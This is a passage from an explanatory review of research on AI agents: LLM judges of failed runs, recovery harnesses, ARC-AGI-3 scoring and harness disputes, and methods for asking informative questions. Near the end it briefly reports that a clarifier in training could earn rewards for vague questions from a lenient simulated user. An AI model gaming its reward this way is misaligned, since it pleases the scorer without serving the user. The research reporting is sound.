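Every judge scored far higher for detecting failure than for locating it, and the researchers conclude that detection is much easier. The last row weakens that conclusion. Three quarters of the terminal runs had failed, and the best judge scored only 2.5 points more on them than a judge that flags every run. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the failures there, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 80% of the correct runs. In the software runs, only GPT-5.5 beat the judge that flags everything. A random guess at the exact step would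 be right only about 3% of the time in a 30-step run. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in about half of the failed software and terminal runs. The judges are poor at locating mistakes, and they are also much worse at detecting failure than an F1 of 88 suggests.

The researchers trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on the annotated runs and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same set. On a set of software tasks, the difference was only 2.2 percentage points.

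An agent that detects a failure can return to an earlier state, but it should keep the evidence of what went wrong. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does this. The harness lists possible causes of the failure and estimates the probability that each is worth pursuing. Before trying a repair, it tests the suspected cause by running a diagnostic command in a copy of the environment. If the repair does not improve the result, the harness restores the earlier files but keeps the evidence. It lowers the priority of repairs that have repeatedly failed, and can also change the priority of related repairs that the agent has not yet tried.

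On 113 terminal tasks, the system raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 5.1 percentage points compared with continuing in a standard harness. The system also saves checkpoints and undoes unsuccessful changes, so the updated probabilities account for at most part of the gain.

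## Working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the agent starts without knowing its goal or what its actions do. An agent that replans after a failure usually knows its goal and roughly what its actions should do. In terms of the formal model, the ARC-AGI-3 agent receives observations and has a list of actions, but it has to work out the states, the transition function and the reward. The AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation, introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. That test and its 2025 successor consist of static puzzles in which a player infers a rule from a few examples. In the new games, players must act to produce the examples they learn from.

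### Games without instructions

On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nothing changes while it thinks. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as flowers. They assume only that a player understands objects, simple geometry and basic physics, and can recognise when something on the screen is pursuing a goal.

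*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists four abilities that its games test. The grid in a game might show a blue square, some grey bars and a striped patch.

- Exploring means pressing keys to see what happens. One key moves the blue square up.
- Modelling means turning such observations into a rule that also covers untried moves, such as "this key moves the square up unless a grey bar is in the way".
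- Setting goals means guessing what counts as winning. Perhaps the square has to reach the striped patch.
- Planning means finding a route to the patch, and changing it if the square does something unexpected.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the controls work, while later levels combine what the player has learned so far. An agent that forgets the first level has to rediscover its rules in the fourth. The foundation checked that random key presses would rarely win. Its limit was one win in 10,000 tries, but it was more lenient with first levels. For example, random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

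### Human players and the score

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for the first time, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game is solvable, not that a typical person solves them all. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

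The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needed on a first attempt. If a is the agent's count for a level and h is the human baseline, then

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished that level, for example the third-lowest of five. Every key press counts, whether the agent is exploring or carrying out a plan, but reasoning and running code don't count. In the report's example, a person needs 10 actions and the agent 100, so the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that needs 20 actions scores 25%, and one that needs 10 scores 100%. In an official run, the agent that needs 100 actions would score zero, because the foundation stops an agent after five times the median human count, which here is 50 actions.

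Finishing a level faster than the baseline earns a small bonus. The maximum score for a level is 115% according to the report's text, but its formula squares that cap, which gives 132%. Either way, the bonus can only make up for slower levels in the same game, because a game's score is capped at 100%.

Later levels count for more, with weights in a five-level game rising from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, while one that matches the human number of actions on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent solved few levels or that it solved many but took more actions than a human.

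The testers who set the human baseline weren't trying to save moves. They received $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer actions. According to OpenAI, the models don't know how they will be scored either.

### From under 1% to 100%

The foundation released 25 of the games to the public and withheld the other 110. It uses 55 of the withheld games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The withheld games are harder and mostly have different mechanics. A high score on the public games shows little by itself, because a developer can study them first. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

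The table gives scores on the semi-private set. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter keeps more of the model's earlier work. The figures come from the technical report, ARC Prize's *Results* page, the foundation's account of GPT-6 Astra and a news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
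|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The *Results* page lists one score per model but not the harness used. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is in the last column because its standard score was much lower.

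In March, the best of the four leading models tested scored 0.5%. By November, several scored almost 100% with the adapter, and the best standard score had reached 81.2%. Progress has been uneven. Among the models the foundation lists for September and October, Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% and Claude Haiku 5.5 2.82%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This must refer to runs with the adapter, because an agent that beat the baseline on so many levels would score well above 62.7%. Even 62.7% is probably better than the average tester would do, since OpenAI puts that average at about 48% on the public games, and people find the held-back games harder.

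Published comparisons often mix the two sets of games or the two harnesses. The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but the first score comes from the public games and the second from the held-back ones. Constantin points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that the widely repeated rise from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra compares different harnesses. With the standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

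The foundation also runs a competition for open-source systems that work offline. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs placed first in the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% in the results of 4 December, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. That score isn't comparable with those in the table because the table covers general models, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built for its tests.

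### What the agent gets to remember

The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write in its replies. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly with it and identified two causes. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 grids fit within this limit. One public game has a level that takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of that level before an agent finished it.

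An agent can do without the record of past steps only if it keeps a correct belief about its environment. In a long game, the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning, which contained most of its ideas about the rules, and dropped messages that contained some of the evidence for those ideas.

OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from turn to turn and old messages were summarised instead of deleted, which is called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and had an interest in a better score, but the foundation also found a large gap in its later tests with the Provider Adapter, which likewise keeps reasoning and compacts long conversations.

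Those tests also varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each action.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

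Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. This is probably because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions can partly rebuild them by reasoning more on each turn, which helps little if it still has them. More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because the model needed fewer actions.

Constantin notes that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter on and reasoning off. There was presumably little private reasoning to preserve in that case, so the high score probably depends more on the history that the adapter keeps. Testing the preserved reasoning and the history separately would show how much each contributes, but OpenAI reports a score only for the two together.

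Another system, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, stores everything the model saw and did and lets the model search this record with code. Their paper on it won first place for best paper in the December results. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness in which the model saves memories and reusable skills, and revises its own prompt while it plays.

An agent can do well even after losing old messages. Tufa Labs' agent, The Duck, was among the winners of a June round of the competition. It runs a small open model, writes Python code and keeps only its instructions and recent history. ARC Prize says the team attributed its success to better base models and the ability to process images, rather than to hand-built tools.

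### Maps of states and rules written as programs

An agent can record what it has tried in a state graph, where each distinct screen is a point and each action is an arrow to the screen that followed. The agent can then see which actions it hasn't tried from each screen, and find the shortest known path back to a screen with untried actions. If two sequences of actions lead to the same screen, they end at the same point in the graph, so the agent doesn't explore that screen twice.

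A system called Blind Squirrel used such a graph in a trial competition in the summer of 2025 and came second, scoring 6.71% on three held-back games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, both searched efficiently but relied on finding a winning combination by chance.

A graph is limited because it records only single cases. Suppose a block can stand on any of 100 squares and four keys move it. The graph then has 400 arrows to fill in, and adding a second block that moves independently raises the number of arrangements to 10,000. A person presses each key once or twice and guesses a rule that covers every arrangement. A graph can also mislead if a game has hidden variables, such as a count of remaining lives that the screen doesn't show, because the same key may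 then have different effects on identical screens.

A rule written as a program covers cases the agent has never seen. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema in which the model works in this way:

1. It decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts the next state from the current one and an action.
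3. It runs the program on past moves and compares the predictions with what happened.
4. It plans inside the program, acts in the real game and revises the program if the result differs from the prediction.

Suppose the program's rules are that grey cells stop the blue square and all other cells let it through. The program predicts the first 20 moves correctly, but on move 21 the square meets a red cell and pushes it. The model adds a rule for red cells, then checks the new program against all 21 moves to make sure it still fits the earlier ones. This corresponds to a strict belief update, which eliminates any set of rules that conflicts with an observation.

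Planning inside the program also improves the score directly, because the agent can simulate a thousand routes without using any actions in the game. Once the program is right, the agent has a planning problem with known rules, and current models are good at many of those.

Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the same games with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. The rise from 38.3% to 95.35% suggests that organised rule-writing adds a lot to memory alone, but two features of the test may exaggerate this gain. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better score. They could also see the public games while building the harness, so the result doesn't show how well Schema would do on the held-back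 games.

A program that matches every past move may still be wrong, because the model could have added a special case for each move without being able to predict anything new. One remedy is to make the model simplify its program at intervals. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...*, notes that an earlier agent combined rules written as a program, scheduled simplification and exact checks against past moves, which left it unclear which of these produced its score. The same question applies to Schema.

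The newest models seem to do some of this without being made to. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Such compact rules also fit easily into notes, which may be one reason Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol even with the standard harness.

### Is the gap about the model or the test?

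Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. Constantin, whose headline credits the harness instead of the model, attributes the higher score to this surrounding software. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gave a reason for this view in April, arguing that a generally intelligent system wouldn't need task-specific help, since a person can walk into the testing centre and solve the games without any. On this view, the standard score reflects the model's own ability, and a low one reveals a real weakness. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* similarly called 7.8% "scandalous" for a model that could refute a mathematical conjecture.

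OpenAI attributes the gap to the test. Its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and they can access that reasoning in OpenAI's products, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions they rarely encounter in use. The comparison with a person walking into the testing centre arguably supports OpenAI, because that person remembers what they were thinking a moment ago.

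Chollet's position is now between these two. In his reply to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. The foundation now publishes scores with both harnesses.

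The foundation's original evidence against harnesses came from a different kind of harness than the Provider Adapter, one that researchers had developed on a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Such a harness can include its designers' understanding of particular games. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for any game, and Astra scored 99.9% on games its developers hadn't seen, so the model itself must have worked out the rules.

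Memory alone isn't enough for a high score. In OpenAI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol had retained reasoning and compaction but scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra had the same two features and scored 99.9% on harder games. Most of the improvement between July and September therefore came from the model, contrary to the headline that the score came from the harness, although the standard harness would have hidden a large part of that improvement.

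The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model chooses what to write down. With the adapter, the leading models all score so close to 100% that the test hardly separates them. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and 31 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Some of these gaps may reflect how well the interface suits each company's models. But poor note-taking also hurt GPT-6.1 Sol in the long laboratory campaigns, and it would matter in any job too long for the harness to keep the full history.

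Neither reading shows how far the skill extends beyond games like these. The foundation suspects that companies trained their models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles resembling the two earlier tests. In one case, Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles although the prompt didn't mention it. Something similar could have happened with ARC-AGI-3 in the months after its release. Even if games are held back so that a model can't memorise them, it may have practised on thousands of similar ones.

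GPT-6 Astra's results in RoboQuest's simulated kitchen also suggest that its success on ARC-AGI-3 is partly specific to that format. It failed most of its attempts in the kitchen, where missing evidence was the most common first error. Some objects there were behind closed doors, and the model saw the rest through a camera. An ARC-AGI-3 agent receives an exact grid every turn, has a few possible actions and can undo many mistakes.

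## Methods that improve questions and exploration

The Schema harness raised scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without changing the models inside it. Developers can improve question-asking in the same way, by having the harness do part of the calculation on every turn. This works with existing models but is slower. Alternatively, developers can train a model to ask better questions unaided. Training costs a lot up front and little afterwards, but the skill may not carry over to tasks unlike those the model was trained on.

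### BED-LLM: calculating the best question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a harness that chooses questions by expected information gain without needing a list of possible answers. The name stands for Bayesian experimental design. On each turn of Twenty Questions, the harness works through these steps:

1. The model lists varied candidates that fit the answers so far, with a goal of at least 15.
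2. The harness checks every candidate against the whole history. It has the model estimate how probable each recorded answer would be if that candidate were the target, and drops the candidate if any of these probabilities is below about 20%. The survivors get equal weight.
3. The model proposes 15 questions that would divide the survivors roughly evenly.
4. The model gives the probability of each answer for every pairing of a question with a candidate. From these, the harness computes each question's expected information gain.
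5. The harness asks the best question and records the answer. Candidates that fit the new answer stay on the list for the next turn. If only one candidate is left, the harness asks whether that is the target.

The check in step 2 is necessary because models suggest names that contradict information they have already been given. After being told that the target was a man associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini listed 15 names, including two women, Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Models also favour a few famous names. When the researchers asked 200 times for a single name, a handful of people, such as Vincent van Gogh, made up most of the replies. Giving every candidate equal weight corrects for this, but it also discards any sound knowledge that one target is more likely than another.

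As in the Battleship study, the formula in step 4 subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the player knew the target:

EIG(q) = H(answer) − average over candidates of H(answer if that candidate is the target)

With the eight animals, the second term is 0 for "Is it a bird?", so the question provides one bit of information. "Is it hungry at the moment?" might also get a "yes" half the time, but knowing the animal wouldn't help predict the answer, so both terms are 1 bit and the question provides no information. A method based only on how evenly the answers split would rate the two questions equally.

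Choudhury and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things. The success rates in the table are averages over all 18 combinations of model and target set. The times are how long Qwen2.5-72B took to play all 100 animal games.

| Method | Average success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks directly | 30% | 26 minutes |
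| Model reasons in writing, then asks | 40% | 35 minutes |
| Model judges which proposed question is best | 39% | 45 minutes |
| Harness picks the most even split | 55% | 2 hours 31 minutes |
| BED-LLM | 71% | 2 hours 29 minutes |
| BED-LLM without the check against the history | 27% | 3 hours 11 minutes |

BED-LLM more than doubled the success rate of asking directly, but took 5.6 times as long. It took no longer than the even-split method, because both use the model's judgements about the same pairings of questions and candidates, and it did much better. Without the check against the history, the same calculation did slightly worse than asking directly. Some of that drop may come from worse final guesses, since the model drew them from the same unreliable list.

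These success rates are not comparable with those from ordinary Twenty Questions, because the researchers also scored a free guess after the last question. The gain was about 50 percentage points for animals but only 25 for things. A likely reason is that "things" is a much broader category, and the calculation can't find a target the model never lists.

The advantage persisted when a different model answered the questions. It was smaller in a test where the model asked simulated users five multiple-choice questions about their taste in films and then recommended ten. In that test, the version that ignored the second term of the formula did no better than asking directly. People's answers to questions about taste are hard to predict even from a full description of their preferences, so a question whose answer is uncertain often reveals little about those preferences.

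### Searching several questions ahead

BED-LLM picks the best next question without considering what the player could ask afterwards. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, looks further ahead. It has the model generate possible questions, the answers to each and the questions that could follow. It rewards each branch of this tree for the information gained, then passes the rewards back up the tree to choose the first question. This can show that a question that splits the possibilities evenly leads to groups that are hard to separate later.

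The tree grows quickly. If the model considers three questions at each point, and each can get a "yes" or a "no", looking three questions ahead involves up to 3 + 18 + 108 = 129 questions. The program repeats this on every turn.

### Treating the answerer as an opponent

Uncertainty of Thoughts assumes that every item on the list is equally likely. In medicine or car repair, the probabilities may be unknown, and avoiding a long delay in finding a dangerous fault can matter more than keeping the average search short. *Game of Thought* (February 2026) therefore treats the search as a game against an opponent who picks the item that will take the longest to find. The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

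Suppose a player has to identify an animal, knowing that there is an 80% chance it is a penguin, a 10% chance it is a horse and a 10% chance it is a cat. The player can ask whether it is a bird, has hooves or purrs. A "yes" identifies the animal, while a "no" leaves two animals and requires a second question.

| Strategy | Average number of questions | Expected number for the hardest animal |
|---|---|---|
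| Always ask about birds first | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | 2 |
| Pick the first question at random | 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 1.67 | 1.67 |

Asking about birds first is best on average. But an opponent who expects this will choose the horse or the cat, so the player will always need two questions. If the player picks the first question at random, the game takes at most 1.67 questions on average, whichever animal the opponent chooses.

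*Game of Thought* builds the same kind of tree as Uncertainty of Thoughts. At the end of each branch, it estimates the number of questions still needed as log₂ of the number of remaining items. It then solves the tree as a small game, using a method from poker programs, picks a question at random according to the resulting probabilities, and repeats the process on the next turn. Building the tree takes nearly all the computation, so the method needs little more computation than Uncertainty of Thoughts.

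The table gives the number of questions that GPT-4.1 needed for the hardest item in each set.

| Set | Items | Asking directly | Uncertainty of Thoughts | Game of Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common items | 136 | 13.8 | 11 | 10.2 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 25 | 7.8 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Diseases | 100 | 16.8 | 13 | 12.2 |
| Car faults | 59 | 12.7 | 9 | 7.9 |

*Game of Thought* needed 0.8 to 1.6 fewer questions than Uncertainty of Thoughts. On three of the four sets, adding lookahead reduced the number of questions more than adding an opponent did. In the disease test, the two methods' games were about the same length on average.

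The worst-case figures for *Game of Thought* are averages over ten games with the hardest item, so a single game can last longer. In the example with three animals, picking questions at random lowers the expected number of questions for the hardest animal to 1.67, but the player may still need two. This randomness doesn't help a doctor who must finish within a fixed number of questions.

The benefit was larger when some items mattered more than others. The researchers gave each disease and car fault a severity from 1 to 10 and multiplied it by the number of questions. *Game of Thought* lowered the worst result for diseases from 110 to 78 with GPT-4.1, and for car faults from 81 to 61. Weighting by severity comes closer to the value of information than counting bits does, because it accounts for the harm a delay would cause.

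These tests are easier than real conversations because the player has the complete list of items and the answers always agree with the model's own classification of them. When the researchers tried to reproduce the original Uncertainty of Thoughts with a separate answerer, the true item often dropped off the list and the game had to restart. BED-LLM is less prone to this error because it uses the probabilities of answers, though a surprising answer can still remove the true item.

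### Training on informative questions

Researchers can also use the information-gain calculation to create training examples, so that it doesn't have to be run during a conversation. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) did this with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The model proposed several questions at each point in games of Twenty Questions, and a program calculated each question's information gain. The researchers then paired informative questions with less informative ones and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair.

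After training, the model's questions were more informative, even in domains it hadn't practised on. Choudhury and colleagues point out that the calculation assumed each candidate determines the answer to a question. The training could therefore reward a question like "Is it hungry at the moment?" if the program treated the model's guesses as facts. A higher score for questions also doesn't guarantee more wins, since better questions alone hardly improved play in the Battleship study.

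### Training on an ideal agent's beliefs

Better questions help little if a model draws the wrong conclusions from the answers. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to draw better conclusions. A simulated user repeatedly chose among flights, and the model had to work out what the user cared about, such as price or the number of stops. The researchers trained the model to imitate the recommendations of an ideal agent that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

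Training on the ideal agent's recommendations worked better than training on the flights the user actually preferred, even though the agent's early recommendations are often wrong because it has seen few choices. The right answers don't show the model what a sensible guess looks like after one or two observations. The skill also carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping. Both tasks still involve inferring preferences from choices, so the result doesn't show that the model would update its beliefs well in a laboratory or a medical interview.

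### Practising many tasks, or imitating one rule

Paprika, introduced in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), aims for wider transfer by training models on ten groups of tasks, including Twenty Questions, Battleship, Mastermind, customer service and bandit problems. The method trains models on their better attempts and also teaches them to prefer these to worse ones. No single strategy works in all ten groups, so training on them should encourage the model to adapt to the feedback it gets.

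The trained models also did better on kinds of task they had not practised, which is broader transfer than Mazzaccara and colleagues or Qiu and colleagues tested. Playing the games to collect useful attempts takes more computation than updating the model. The researchers reduced this computation by choosing more games from tasks on which the model still had a lot to learn.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, took a narrower approach and taught models to imitate the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB). Their bandit problems had 5 or 20 options, named either with meaningless letters or as items of clothing. In a harder set, the model recommended films to users with different tastes. The researchers tried to pass on the rule in three ways:

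- The harness computed each option's average reward and exploration bonus and put both numbers in the prompt.
- The prompt included examples of UCB playing the game.
- The researchers trained the model on such examples.

In the earlier example with two arms, the harness would give the model 0.6 and 0.705 for arm A and 0.5 and 1.576 for arm B. The model then only has to add each pair and pick the larger total. A harness that can compute these numbers could also make the choice, so providing them makes most sense when the model must also consider something the rule leaves out.

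All three methods showed promise compared with giving the model only the raw history. After training on UCB's choices, the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to UCB at recommending films. Nie and colleagues also report that the training generalised well to other domains and let smaller models explore better than larger ones. These domains were all bandit problems, so the transfer is narrower than Paprika's. A model that imitates a good rule also learns its weaknesses. For example, UCB ignores the names of the options even when they are helpful. Schmied and colleagues' reinforcement learning avoids this problem in principle because it rewards results instead of agreement with a rule.

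### Rewarding a question for what its answer changes

Imitation and preference training need examples of good behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, but scoring only the final result doesn't show which question helped. CIGAsk (September 2026) adds a score for each question the model asks. Li and colleagues introduced it in the study where they found that Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification more often when questions about financial tables were clear than when they were incomplete.

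The score compares two versions of the same conversation, one with the user's reply and one without it. A separate copy of the model, which training leaves unchanged, estimates how probable the correct final answer is in each:

gain = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without it)

If the reply raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, or 1.10, and the reward is 0.3 times the gain, or 0.33. If the probability stays at 0.2, the reward is zero, no matter what else the reply reveals. Unlike a count of bits about the user, this reward includes only information that bears on the task.

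The model could still avoid asking questions, so CIGAsk also rewards the decision to ask. When the user's request is incomplete, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. When the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly. The rest of the reward depends on how closely the final answer matches the correct one.

In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, which the table listed for two years. A model without this training asked for "more context", learned nothing and gave 131,028. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019 and correctly answered 73,260.

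| Qwen2.5-7B on the financial questions | Answer score | Asked when incomplete | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without either added reward | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful replies | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for deciding when to ask | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
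| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

Training on example conversations did not teach the model to ask for clarification at all. The reward for deciding when to ask had a much larger effect on how often it asked than the reward for useful replies, which improved its answers after asking. But because most of the questions it received were clear, about three in five of the trained model's requests for clarification were still unnecessary, down from about six in seven before training. Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same method, was more selective. It asked for clarification on 81% of incomplete questions and 3% of clear ones, and only about one in six of its requests was unnecessary.

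Li and colleagues describe CIGAsk as transferring across datasets, but they retrained the model on each of their other two clarification datasets, using the same settings, so those results show that the method transfers rather than the trained model. To test a trained model on new material, they used two sets of general-knowledge questions. Its answers stayed about as good as before, and it asked for clarification on 6% of the questions in one set and 9% in the other. This shows that the training didn't make the model ask about everything, but it provides little evidence of how well the model would handle incomplete requests in a new field.

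Training took about 22 hours on eight H100 GPUs. It also required correct answers, labels marking which questions were incomplete, and a simulated user that gave accurate replies. When the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the answer score fell to 0.68. That model replied correctly in only one of eight cases checked.

### A trained clarifier for other agents

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that a trained skill can transfer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only to ask the user questions on behalf of another agent. After the agent uses a tool, such as an order database, this clarifier decides whether to ask a question. The clarifier's reward is the increase in the probability it gives to a full description of what the user wants.

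The researchers trained the clarifier only on retail tasks from τ-bench, the test of service agents. They then tested it with five agents and added airline tasks, which have different tools and rules.

| Average over five agents | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
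| Trained Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The trained clarifier helped every agent and added only 0.3 steps per task on average. The gain was larger on the airline tasks, which it was not trained on, but there were only 50 of these, so 5.4 percentage points is fewer than three extra successes per agent.

Asking questions also helps little if the agent can't do the task even when it knows what the user wants. Qwen3-8B, the agent used during development, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without clarification and on only 18.0% when given the user's full intentions from the start. The clarifier raised its success rate to 17.8%, nearly as much as full information did, but the agent still failed more than four fifths of the tasks.

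The two projects got different results when the model being trained scored its own questions. The rewards of Deng and colleagues' clarifier rose steadily during training, but the answer score of Li and colleagues' model fell from 0.80 to 0.61. The tasks and training methods differ, so a fixed scorer may be necessary only in some set-ups. Deng and colleagues also needed a strict simulated user that revealed facts only in reply to specific questions, because with a more helpful one the clarifier could earn rewards for vague questions.

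### Do reasoning models still need the added calculation?

The tests of BED-LLM and *Game of Thought* used models without a reasoning mode. Newer models can do more of this work themselves. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models apply Bayes' rule almost perfectly in simple cases where the prompt states the probabilities, and can handle harder ones with code. In Battleship, added calculations helped the small Llama-4-Scout outperform GPT-5 but hardly improved GPT-5. A fixed procedure for choosing questions therefore probably adds much less to a strong reasoning model than the results for GPT-4o suggest.

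A harness that runs a calculation on every turn may still help a model that can do the calculation itself, because the model doesn't always do it. In the game with Wikipedia paragraphs, some of the newest models kept asking questions that split the list unevenly. GPT-6.1 Sol could have used its solver to find which facts would change a plan, but it showed only a slight preference for those facts.

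Added calculation sometimes also saves money. The Battleship results showed that a small model with a good harness can be the cheaper way to reach a given score. BED-LLM added a little over a minute per game for Qwen2.5-72B, so CIGAsk's 22 hours of training equal the extra time of roughly 1,100 games. This comparison gives only an order of magnitude because the models, tasks and possibly the hardware differ, but it suggests that training is worthwhile when a system will handle many thousands of similar conversations.

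None of these studies ran a direct test, which would let a current reasoning model run code within a fixed token budget and compare its questions with and without BED-LLM's procedure. The procedure also takes the probability of each answer from the model, so better arithmetic can't correct errors in those probabilities. In the biology experiments described earlier, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged how much one result revealed about another. A harness that used those judgements would get the information gain wrong even if its calculations were correct.
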